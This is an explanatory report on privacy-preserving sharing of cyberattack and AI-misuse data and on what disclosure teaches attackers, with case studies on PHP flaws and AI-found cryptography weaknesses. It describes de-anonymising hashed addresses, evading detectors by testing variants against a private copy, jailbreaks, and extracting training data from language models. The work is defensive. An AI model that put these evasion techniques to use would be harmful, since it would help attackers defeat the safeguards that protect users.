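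IP addresses are easier to disguise than prose because they have a fixed form. An address of the older type, IPv4, has 32 bits, written as four numbers. Truncation disguises an address by setting its last bits to zero. Truncating 16 bits turns 129.132.91.35, and every other address that starts with 129.132, into 129.132.0.0.

Burkhart, Brauckhoff and colleagues (2008), in *The Risk-Utility Tradeoff for IP Address Truncation*, measured how much truncating addresses impairs attack detection. They used three weeks of complete traffic records from the Swiss academic network, in which they had labelled the scans and flooding attacks by hand. One way to detect such attacks is to count the addresses in use and raise an alarm when the number jumps. For addresses inside the network, this count became useless after a cut of only 4 bits, which merges addresses in groups of 16. For outside addresses,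 a different measure, how evenly the traffic was spread among them, worked almost as well after a cut of 20 bits. The network saw only a few outside machines in each block of 256, so cutting the first few bits lost little information, whereas nearly all the inside addresses were active. An organisation could therefore truncate outside addresses heavily and still support detection by the second measure. But recipients could not block an attacker's server by its truncated address without also blocking many innocent ones.

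A second method gives each address a consistent substitute. The prefix-preserving version also keeps neighbouring addresses together, so 129.132.91.35 and 129.132.91.177 might become 22.5.99.76 and 22.5.99.41. *On the Utility of Anonymized Flow Traces for Anomaly Detection* (Burkhart, Brauckhoff and May, 2008) found that, of the common methods it compared, only the prefix-preserving one did not weaken detection.

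Giving neighbouring machines substitute addresses that start the same way also gives attackers the most help in undoing the disguise. *Sharing Computer Network Logs for Security and Privacy* describes an attacker who sends a few distinctive probes to an organisation, waits for it to publish its disguised logs, and looks for the probes in them. Each match shows which machine a substitute stands for. It also reveals part of the addresses of neighbouring machines that the attacker never probed, because their substitutes start the same way. According to *Preserving Both Privacy and Utility in Network Trace Anonymization* (2018), an attacker who can probe every part of the network could recover all the addresses. This exposes the attacked organisation, because the attacker can now map its network.

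### Hashing and secret keys

Hashing seems to hide addresses better. The sender publishes only a short code computed from each address, and recipients compute the codes of the addresses in their own logs and look for matches. Nobody can calculate backwards from the code to the address.

An attacker can, however, hash all of the roughly 4.3 billion (2³²) IPv4 addresses and look up the published code in the resulting table. Princeton CITP's *Four cents to deanonymize* reports that one rented machine computes 450 billion hashes a second with MD5, an old and fast method. At that speed, hashing every address takes about a hundredth of a second, and a method a thousand times slower would take about ten seconds. The same attack works on email addresses, because lists of real ones are easy to get. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC, has warned companies not to call hashed data anonymous.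 It brought a case against the counselling service BetterHelp, alleging that it sent Facebook hashed email addresses of people seeking therapy, knowing that Facebook would reverse the hashes.

A secret key prevents this. The sender mixes the key into each calculation, and *FLAIM*, a paper on anonymising computer logs, explains that an outsider cannot compute the table without it. Anyone who holds the key still can, so the data are pseudonymised, meaning that someone with extra information can link them to a person. Nobody can do this with anonymised data. Keeping the link can be useful. berthub.eu's *Encrypting IP Addresses* proposes encrypting addresses in logs and leaving the key with a privacy officer, who decrypts an address only when an analyst finds something suspicious.

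Keys work less well between organisations. If two banks use different keys, the same hostile address gets two different codes and the banks cannot match them. If they share a key, each bank can reverse the codes the other publishes. A sharing body could hold the key and do the matching, but then both banks must trust it with the addresses. A key also does not prevent the probing attack, because each address still has one consistent code.

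### Releasing only what several members have seen

A sharing body can also hold back an item until a minimum number of members have reported it. This rule resembles *k*-anonymity, a property of data in which each person's record looks the same as those of at least *k* − 1 others. If the minimum is five, readers of a warning learn that at least five members saw the attack but not which ones. This mainly protects the attacked organisations and the sources. It protects users only if the released item contains nothing about them.

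The rule can still reveal too much if the members are alike. If all five are hospitals in one city, a reader who learns the sector and region can guess who they are. *L*-diversity, an extension of *k*-anonymity, therefore also requires variety within each group. A hostile member can also weaken the minimum by sending four false reports of an address and waiting to see whether one real report triggers the release.

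Waiting for more reports delays the warning. In the earlier example of an attacker who hits one organisation an hour, the warning took effect after 12 hours, when there were 12 victims. If the sharing body waits for five victims to report, the fifth report comes four hours after the first, so the number of victims rises to 16. That may be acceptable for a mass campaign. But an attack on only two organisations would never reach the minimum of five reports, so the members would get no warning.

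### Matching two lists without revealing them

Two organisations can also use private set intersection to find the entries their lists share, such as addresses, without showing each other the rest. In one version, each side converts its addresses into large numbers, raises each number to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. They exchange the results, and each side repeats the step on the other's numbers with its own secret power. Because (*x*^*a*)^*b* equals (*x*^*b*)^*a*, an address on both lists ends up as the same number, while the others remain unreadable.

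This method suits a search for past attacks. A bank can compare the addresses in its logs with another bank's list of hostile servers and learn which of them had already contacted it. It learns nothing about servers that have not yet contacted it, so it cannot block them in advance unless it runs the comparison for every new connection. Either bank could also cheat by filling its list with guesses, so the method needs a limit on list size. It also does not match two versions of a prompt that differ by one word.

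Mohaisen and colleagues thought computations of this kind were too slow for the volume of threat data that organisations exchange. They suggested splitting each record so that only the sensitive fields go through the slow computation and the rest is sent in plain form.

### Adding noise to counts

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee for published statistics. It applies to a procedure *M* that includes some randomness. Take two sets of data, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one person's records are missing from *D′*. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

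Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Including or leaving out one person's records can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

For a count, such as the number of users who received a certain malicious message, the usual method adds random noise from the Laplace distribution. One person changes the count by at most 1, so noise *z* with the probability density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|*z*|) satisfies ε-differential privacy. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1.

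Noise of that size is less than 1% of a count of 200 but about 70% of a count of 2. Suppose a sharing body publishes noisy counts for 1,000 attack patterns, most of which nobody has used yet. The noise would raise about 7% of the zeros to 2 or more, so close to 70 unused patterns would look as active as one with two real victims. The body could tell members to ignore any count below 7, which would leave about one false alarm in every two releases. But a pattern with two real victims would then reach 7 only about once in 300 times.

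More frequent publication makes this worse because each release uses up some of the privacy budget. If the same person's records can affect 30 daily counts and the total ε has to stay at 1, each day gets an ε of 1/30 and the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 42. That would hide a count of 20 but leave a count of 200 readable.

Differential privacy works well for reports on which types of attack are common, but badly for early warnings about new attacks with only one or two known victims. A larger ε reduces the noise but weakens privacy. At ε = 5, one person's records can change the probability of a result by a factor of almost 150.

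### Fingerprints of prompts

BinaryShield applies similar noise to individual prompts. After replacing personal details with placeholders, it converts the prompt into an embedding. It then reduces each number in the embedding to one bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise, and flips some bits at random. Other services can compare the resulting fingerprint with fingerprints of prompts in their own logs. Fingerprints that differ in only a few bits probably come from prompts with similar meanings, so a reworded attack can still match.

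Each bit keeps its value with probability e^α/(e^α + 1) and flips otherwise, so a higher value of the parameter α means less noise. Gill and colleagues mixed attacks with real WildChat messages to make a set of 50,000 entries, then searched for each attack using a paraphrase of it.

| Setting | Bits flipped | Correct attack ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.75 | 32% | 14.2% |
| α = 1 | 27% | 44.1% |
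| α = 1.25 | 22% | 62.4% |
| α = 1.5 | 18% | 72.6% |
| Full embedding, no protection | 0% | 86.0% |

At α = 2, with 100,000 entries, the correct attack came first in 79.2% of searches, compared with 85.3% for the unprotected embedding. It was among the first five results in 92.9% of searches, compared with 96.5%. The loss in accuracy is small, and the fingerprints were 38 times faster to search.

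Privacy at that setting is hard to judge. The α applies to each bit separately, and a fingerprint in their main tests has 768 bits. For two prompts whose fingerprints differ in every bit, the guarantee for the whole prompt corresponds to an ε of 768 × 2, or 1,536, compared with the 1 used for the count above. A bound that loose is practically meaningless. In practice, privacy depends on how hard it is to reconstruct a prompt from the scrambled bits. Others have reconstructed text from full embeddings, which is why BinaryShield does not share those. Gill and colleagues did not try to reconstruct prompts from their own fingerprints. All their prompts were in English, and GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so real attackers' variations may be harder to match.

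Gill and colleagues designed the system for services within one company, and they suggest weaker noise there because other safeguards apply. Rival developers would presumably want stronger noise. At α = 1, the correct attack ranked first only about half as often as it did without protection.

### MITRE's anonymised incident reports

Besides CVE, MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. In autumn 2024 it added a service for sharing AI incidents. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes the service. Partners in the project included Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the security firm CrowdStrike. Reports use a format based on STIX and cover the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the organisation detected the attack. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident through a public website, but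 only a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. According to IT Brew (2024), organisations get membership of that group in exchange for reporting.

Members therefore see a sanitised version, but the reporting organisation has to trust MITRE with whatever it submits. This protects the attacked organisation and the source from other members. How well it protects users depends on how thoroughly MITRE or the sender cleans the text, and the re-identification studies suggest that removing names would not be enough for long conversations.

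The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), a MITRE research centre, made faster sharing of anonymised incidents one of its aims for 2025. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported on that phase of the work in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. They listed more than 45 new attack techniques, more than 20 new case studies and a first report under a new process for responding quickly to major incidents. They did not say how many incidents organisations had submitted or received, so it is hard to tell whether anonymity has persuaded companies to report. Case studies also differ from anonymised reports. One that MITRE published in 2024 names the software involved (Ray, a tool for running AI workloads) and explains how attackers abused it for seven months.

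### Summaries, rewritten prompts and detectors

AI companies can share reports or summaries based on their logs instead of the logs themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse of their models that mostly describe what banned users were trying to do, without the full conversations. Summaries can also be automated. Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to summarise users' conversations, then groups the summaries using embeddings to show patterns.

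A summary leaves out the attack's exact wording, so a recipient cannot test the attack on its own model. It can also include facts that identify someone. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an AI agent that correctly named one person from masked ChatGPT logs belonging to a group of at most 12. The agent combined a rough location, a role, a research topic and the timing of career events, all of which a careful summary might include. This was a single confirmed case in a very small group.

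Rewriting the prompt keeps it usable for tests. The sender keeps the attack method but changes the story, so a message about a named patient becomes one about an invented customer. Microsoft took a simpler approach and removed the companies' names from the sample prompts it published from the planted-memory links. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that the subject has to change as well as the style. The sender then has to check that the rewritten prompt still works, because some jailbreaks depend on exact characters.

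A company can also train a detector on its private logs and share only the detector. Recipients can run it at once, but a model can reveal its training data. Colter and colleagues cite researchers who extracted more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT, some with personal details, for $200 in query fees. A detector that only outputs a score reveals far less than a chatbot, but anyone who has the whole model can study it for as long as they like.

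### Training a detector together

In federated learning, several organisations train one detector without pooling their logs. A coordinator sends each member the same starting model. Each member trains it on its own logs and sends back only the model's updated internal numbers. The coordinator averages these, giving more weight to members with more data, and sends out the result for another round. If member *i* has *nᵢ* of the *n* total examples and returns the numbers *wᵢ*, the new model is the sum of (*nᵢ*/*n*) × *wᵢ* over all members.

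The logs stay where they are, but the coordinator can sometimes infer their contents from the returned numbers. Members can reduce this risk by encrypting their contributions so that the coordinator sees only the sum, or by limiting the size of each change and adding noise. Encryption also makes it harder to catch a hostile member that has trained its copy to ignore a certain attack, because the coordinator can no longer inspect individual contributions.

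Averaging also weakens rare signals. If ten members have equal amounts of data and only one has seen a new jailbreak, that member's update gets a tenth of the weight in the first round, and the other nine updates may change the model in the opposite direction. The coordinator can give that member more weight, but the shared model then depends more on that member's logs and reveals more about them.

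## What do attackers learn when defenders share?

Anonymising an attack record protects the people who appear in it, but attackers can still learn about the defence. They read public warnings, buy the products they want to defeat and sometimes obtain what defenders tell one another in confidence. How much this helps them depends on whether the defence relies on secrecy.

### Defences that survive publication

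In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Modern encryption follows this principle. The designs of standard ciphers are public, and users keep only their keys secret. A key is often a random number with 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If a key leaks, its owner can generate a new one and keep using the same cipher.

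A learned detector usually has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. Its secrets are the features it uses and the score at which it blocks, and an attacker who knows them can work out what to change. Skylight did this to Cylance's antivirus in about a week. The maker cannot replace these secrets as easily as a key, because retraining the model also changes the scores of legitimate files. Proofpoint's newer spam engine came closer to having a key. Its scoring changed constantly and differed for each recipient, so a copy trained on one mailbox would reveal less about the scoring for another.

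An adaptive attacker is someone who studies a defence and changes method to defeat it. In 2025, researchers acting as adaptive attackers defeated most of the published language model defences they tested.

Some protections for AI systems do pass Kerckhoffs's test, so defenders can describe them in public without weakening them. Google stopped Gemini Cloud Assist from showing clickable links in its log summaries, and an attacker who knows this still cannot put one there. Removing passwords that an AI code reviewer does not need works the same way.

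### Swire's model of disclosure

Kerckhoffs's principle gives designers a goal, but defenders also have to decide what to publish about systems that fall short of it. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a way to decide that the American legal scholar Peter Swire proposed in 2004, based on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire used it to find out where each of two contradictory slogans holds, the computer specialists' "there is no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships".

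| | Attackers gain little | Attackers gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders gain a lot** | Open source, such as the design of a cipher | Information sharing, such as a working exploit sent to antivirus firms |
| **Defenders gain little** | Public domain, such as facts everybody can look up | Military, such as a map of a minefield |

Swire attributes the difference to how easily computer attackers can usually try again. A hidden trap works well against the first assault on a military base, but badly against someone who can probe a firewall or a copy of a program thousands of times and learn from each attempt. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that Swire's model has a separate variable for how much an attacker learns from each attack, and that secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance. The model rates its variables only as high or low, so it can't be used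 to decide close cases.

One AI product can contain both types of defence. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user sees the refusal immediately and can reword the request and try again, whereas a monitor that silently flags the conversation for staff gives the user no feedback. Attackers can work out how the refusal filter behaves by testing it, so describing it helps them less than describing the monitor would.

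Swire also thought disclosure does more good when a product has many independent users, when the defender cannot reach only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them to install a fix. These conditions fit ordinary software better than an AI assistant that runs on its maker's servers, where the company can install the fix for everybody.

### Publishing AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether arguments from software security also hold for AI research. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. Critics replied that criminals could build their own generator and that defenders needed the model to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that such arguments assume a good fix exists. A software patch often takes a few weeks to write, removes the flaw and reaches users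 automatically. But when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

In their framework, which is more detailed than Swire's, what attackers gain depends on whether they would have found the knowledge anyway, whether they have the skill to use it and whether they can turn knowledge of a defence into an attack. What defenders gain depends on whether they already knew, whether an effective fix exists and how many people have to act before the fix protects everyone.

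Attackers gain most from a publication when they are skilled enough to use it but not to discover its contents themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill a "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what researchers release. A general idea mainly helps experts, while finished code also helps people who could not have written it.

Since 2020, capable AI models have probably changed how much attackers gain when a flaw is published. An attacker with such a model can turn a description into working code, so withholding the code stops fewer people. They are also more likely to find the flaw without help, which reduces what publication adds.

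### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In August 2026 researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, found two flaws that could let a stranger take over a web server. Wiz's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said the flaws had existed for decades and that AI models had made it much easier to show that attackers could use them.

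The PHP team planned to publish a fix on 22 October. It gave the patches early to Linux distributors and others who package PHP, so that their users could update as soon as the news came out, but the information leaked before then. The table combines the PHP Foundation's account, as reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), with Amazon's account, from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

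| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread on a forum and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP team moves the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly posts a video of its exploit working |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Working exploits begin to reach Amazon's decoys |
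| 21 October, 07:41 | The security firm Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP team publishes the fix |

The leaked CVE numbers revealed little by themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, the forum post also described the type of flaw and the affected versions, but got the date and severity wrong. The video was more useful to attackers. It contained no code, but the PHP Foundation believes copies of it helped people work out the method.

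Chainguard's early release may have been even more useful to attackers, because anyone could compare its software with the unrepaired version. The PHP Foundation sharply criticised the release, but the first exploits had reached Amazon more than five hours earlier, so they cannot have come from it. No public leak explains the attempt on 17 October either, and Amazon does not know how that attacker got an exploit. Someone inside the circle may have leaked the details, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently.

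Far more activity followed the official release than followed any of the leaks. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and later millions. Many of these may have been tests by researchers. The PHP team still had to publish the fix so that administrators could install it.

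The speed was typical. CrowdStrike (2026), a security firm, examined attacks it had observed on flaws with a published working exploit. Between January and June 2026, 88% of this exploitation took place within 48 hours of the exploit's publication. The figure leaves out exploits that nobody used and attacks that CrowdStrike did not see, so it is not the share of public exploits that attackers use. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) adds that this year's report counts automated attacks for the first time, so it is not directly comparable with earlier editions. A published exploit therefore leaves defenders about two days at most.

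The PHP flaws did less damage than many people feared. Three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, most through firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains that an attacker needed to know the exact version and build of PHP on the target. The rush to respond also caused disruption, as the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and others took websites offline. Australia's signals agency took down the site that carried its own guidance on the flaws.

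Under both models, publication is the better choice here, because millions of independent administrators had to act and the fix worked. The main weakness under both is that some sites will remain unpatched. About 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported, and their owners could not simply install the ordinary update. The team released separate patches for some old versions, but sites that never apply them will stay vulnerable to a method that attackers now know.

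A later PHP notice disclosed a problem before the full fix was ready. In its *News Archive* (2026), the PHP team asked users to switch off one feature until the next release and described the unusual combination of settings that made an attack possible. Attackers learned where to look, but few sites were at risk, and their owners could protect themselves in a minute. An early notice seems justified when users have such a simple workaround.

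### Indicators that alert the attacker

Attackers can look up their own server addresses and file fingerprints on public threat lists. If they find a match, they know that somebody has noticed them and can easily move to a new server, and the defenders then lose track of them.

Suppose an attacker uses one server to control computers in 20 companies, and one of the companies discovers the server. If that company publishes the server's address, the other 19 can search their logs for it, but the attacker may switch to a hidden second server before they do. If an information-sharing body instead warns all 20 privately and they cut the connection at the same hour, the attacker loses access to all of them at once. But the first company does not know who the other victims are, so the body has to warn a much larger group and hope that nobody acts early.

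Waiting is a poor choice against an attack that spreads quickly. If an attack claims one new victim an hour, waiting two days for coordinated action would allow up to 48 more break-ins. A mass phishing campaign therefore calls for immediate publication. Quiet sharing works better against slow, careful intruders, who would notice a public listing.

An indicator can also reveal which organisation detected the attack. Galloway and colleagues traced files through the security industry by giving each copy its own web address. Attackers can do the same by sending each target a different link. When one of the links appears on a shared list, they know which target reported it, even if the sharing body removed the target's name. Holding back items that only one member has seen would prevent this, but it would also delay warnings about new attacks.

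Decoy servers lose value when attackers recognise them. Whoever sent the exploit attempt on 17 October can now work out that it reached one of Amazon's decoys. Amazon gave the date but described the source only as an address linked to a commercial anonymity service, and it waited until the fix was out to publish. By then the details were useful to people investigating earlier break-ins, and the attacker could do little with them except avoid that decoy.

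Blocking a user has a similar effect for AI companies. A user whose jailbreak stops working on five companies' models on the same day can guess that the companies share information. This seems to reveal little, because users find out within minutes that a jailbreak has stopped working, whether or not anyone shared it.

### Detection methods

Shevlane and Dafoe use "transferability" to mean how easily someone can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. Their example is Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write and recognise fake news articles. When the researchers used the detector to filter Grover's output, the remaining articles were harder to detect. The detector improved again only after training on many of the new articles. Anyone with a copy of a detector can filter their own attacks in this way. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to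 make detectors freely available.

If a filter catches 99% of the variants of a malicious message, an attacker who sends one variant has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who tests variants on a private copy of the filter has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes after 100 tries and a 95% chance after 300, assuming each variant has an independent chance of passing. A real attacker does better if the copy also shows a score, as Cylance's product did. Without the copy, the attacker has to test variants on the live service, whose staff may notice 100 blocked messages from one account.

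Keeping the text of a rule secret does not fully hide the rule once it is in use, as Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* argues about the PHP flaws. When a large network starts to block certain requests, outsiders can send test requests, see which ones get through and infer what the rule detects. Fastly accuses an unnamed competitor of blocking the PHP attack across its network before the agreed date and so disclosing the flaw. Fastly sells a rival service, but its technical point is sound and directly applies Swire's remark about repeated easy attempts. The early block protected the competitor's customers sooner but put everyone else at risk.

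A defender can limit the loss by sharing rules that are quick to replace. If attackers evade a keyword search, its owner can write another within hours, but a trained model takes much longer to replace.

### Leaks from trusted circles

Defenders often share the most sensitive items only with a selected group. The risk of a leak rises with the number of members. If each of *n* members independently leaks with probability *p*, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

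| Chance that each member leaks | 10 members | 50 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

If each member has a 2% chance of leaking, a leak becomes more likely than not once the group has 35 members. Members are also rarely the only people who know. If each of 10 members tells five colleagues or clients who are equally likely to leak, 60 people know and the probability of a leak rises from 18% to 70%. If the 2% risk applies to each month, a group of 10 that has to keep a secret for three months has about a 45% chance of a leak.

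Sharing a secret with a mid-sized group of fifty members makes a leak likely but may leave most users unprotected, so the defender takes much of the risk of publication without getting most of the benefit. A group of that size is best suited to secrets that will be public within days.

#### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can prepare protections for their customers. In July 2025 attackers broke into dozens of government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft had investigated whether a leak from this early-warning programme led to the attacks. Microsoft then limited access for members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the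 government, including China.

About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme, according to Windows Central. Microsoft now sends them a more general written description instead of working exploit code, at the same time as it releases the fix. Digital Watch's *Microsoft limits certain companies’ access to the SharePoint early warning system* says that Beijing denied involvement in the hacking and that Microsoft did not name the companies affected. Microsoft published no proof of a leak. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, says this was not the first such episode.

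Whether the change helps depends on which members were likely to leak. In an imaginary programme of 100 members who each leak with a probability of 2%, cutting off 12 of them lowers the chance of a leak only from 87% to 83%. The restriction makes much more sense if members who must report to their government are far more likely than the others to pass the details on, which appears to be Microsoft's reasoning. Microsoft also limited what those members could leak. A member that receives only a description, on the day of the fix, cannot give attackers a head start. However, its own customers wait longer for protection, because the company has to start writing its protections when attackers start writing their exploits.

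Microsoft also relies on penalties. Its contract forbids members to take part in attacks, and it says it suspends or removes those who break the rules. But a company can't punish a leaker if it can't tell which of dozens of recipients was responsible. Giving each recipient a slightly different version of a description would help to trace leaks, much as marked files help researchers trace threat data.

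#### How word of the PHP flaws escaped

The self-employed consultant whose forum post drew attention to the PHP flaws had no connection with the companies involved. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant apologised and explained that a contact had said there was no embargo, after hearing the same from her own contact. The news had passed through at least two people by then, and the embargo condition had been lost along the way.

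Chainguard, however, had received the patches under the agreed conditions. Dan Lorenc, its chief executive, defended the early release, saying that the company decided on it after talking to several other researchers and notified the group immediately. By then the CVE numbers and the video were public, and customers were exposed. The PHP Foundation replied that Chainguard had disregarded weeks of coordination.

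These breaches happened within 17 hours of one another, so the members of a circle do not leak independently, although the formula assumes they do. Once a secret is partly out, the other members have less reason to keep it and may gain by being first. For a given average risk, this clustering makes it somewhat more likely that a secret never leaks, but a secret that does leak gets out more completely.

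Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* criticises the rush for publicity that followed the first leak. Akamai, which sells security services, accepts that a company could reasonably confirm the leak while withholding technical details, but condemns a researcher who published a working exploit before the fix. It concedes that Traffic Light Protocol labels are not legally binding. A label can work only if it stays attached to the message, so embargo organisers can make it more likely to work by stating the condition in every message and naming who may lift it.

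### Cryptographic weaknesses disclosed without details

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had first told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, and said it concerned algorithms in current use.

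Shevlane and Dafoe's questions help explain the choice. Post-quantum standards offer a fix, but the world's banks, browsers and governments need years to adopt them. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods now would help attackers against everyone who has not yet switched. The danger would also outlast the switch, because new standards cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. There is therefore a case for keeping these methods secret much longer than the details of a software bug.

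Attackers still learned from the statement that such weaknesses exist, that an AI model can find them and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with strong models could do the same. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Secrecy therefore gives defenders time, but nobody outside those laboratories can estimate how much.

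The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. The joint statement makes a related argument, that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports her view that the recent findings call for adaptable defences but do not show that current encryption has failed. Goldwasser co-founded the encryption company Duality Technologies, so she has a business interest in the field. The argument for stress-testing supports continuing the research, but someone who accepts it can still favour keeping the methods secret for now.

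The lack of detail left organisations unable to check for themselves whether they were at risk. Proto Thema's *Τι φοβούνται οι δημιουργοί της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης;* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who said on 2 December that the company had learned of something very serious but could not yet give all the details. On the same day the US government issued one notice warning of a significant threat and another denying that there was an immediate and widespread one. Neither notice identified the affected systems or the extent of the problem.

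A different set of findings had already prompted rumours in late November. Anthropic had shared results on lattice cryptography, a basis for some post-quantum standards, with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title on 29 November. By the next morning someone had recovered the title. Specialists could guess a title made from the usual words of their field, much as attackers can guess hashed internet addresses.

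The lattice results turned out to be harmless in practice. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Elliot Glazer, a critic quoted by thezvi, blamed the "unnecessary panic" on the people who had kept the paper secret for weeks. But those people did not know at the start whether the result was dangerous, and they were checking. A short public notice that current systems were safe, issued as soon as the reviewers were sure, would have taken little effort and reduced rumours.

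### What secrecy hides from customers

Secrecy can also hide the fact that a defence does not work. Determined attackers test a product until they find its weak points, whereas customers usually rely on what the maker tells them, so attackers may know about a weakness that customers do not. Swire discusses the motive for such secrecy in a later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. Companies keep secrets to beat competitors as well as to stop attackers, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applies.

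A problem that stays with a few insiders can go unfixed until attackers exploit it, as happened with PHP. Its maintainers had known since 2024 about the memory problem that led to the 2026 exploits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, work on it "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months", and the PHP Foundation has admitted a "structural failure". The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and a fix risked breaking third-party extensions.

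Publishing the problem in 2024 might have attracted money or volunteers when very few people had the skill to exploit it. It would also have given attackers a known, unfixed weakness to work on as AI models improved. A private report to the large companies that depend on PHP would have avoided much of that danger, and a publication deadline would have forced a decision sooner.

Outside reviewers can check a defence that has not been published. Anthropic used outside review for its lattice results, which 21 cryptographers examined as the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group later asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Such negative results help defenders choose a system to rely on, and they give attackers little beyond saving them wasted effort.

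A maker of AI security tools could let outside specialists attack its product with full knowledge of how it works, then publish how often they succeeded and how many false alarms the product raises, while keeping the features and thresholds private. Customers would learn how strong the defence is against attackers who adapt to it, which an ordinary detection rate does not measure. If each of five reviewers independently had a 2% chance of leaking the private details, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. That is a reasonable risk where the alternative is no independent check. If a maker refuses even this, customers have good reason to suspect that it keeps its methods secret to protect its sales.

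### Who should receive what

These cases suggest a different audience for each kind of information that a defender can pass on.

| Item | Audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that a flaw exists | The public, once people can do something about it | Users can update or switch a feature off, and attackers learn only where to look |
| Indicators | Sharing bodies at once, and the public during mass attacks | They go out of date quickly, so delay wastes them |
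| Description of method | Makers of similar products at once, the public after the fix | Makers need it to test their own products, and skilled attackers can rebuild the attack from it |
| Working exploit | The maker, and the few firms that must prepare protection | Even unskilled attackers can use it, often within two days |
| Detection rule or model | The people who run it, and outside reviewers | Attackers can test against it in private for as long as it stays in use |

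Defenders should share an attack method widely and early if attackers already use it, because secrecy then only keeps it from other defenders. They should widen the audience more slowly if the fix will take years to install, as with the cryptographic weaknesses. Defences that meet Kerckhoffs's principle can be published without restriction, which lets other companies copy them.

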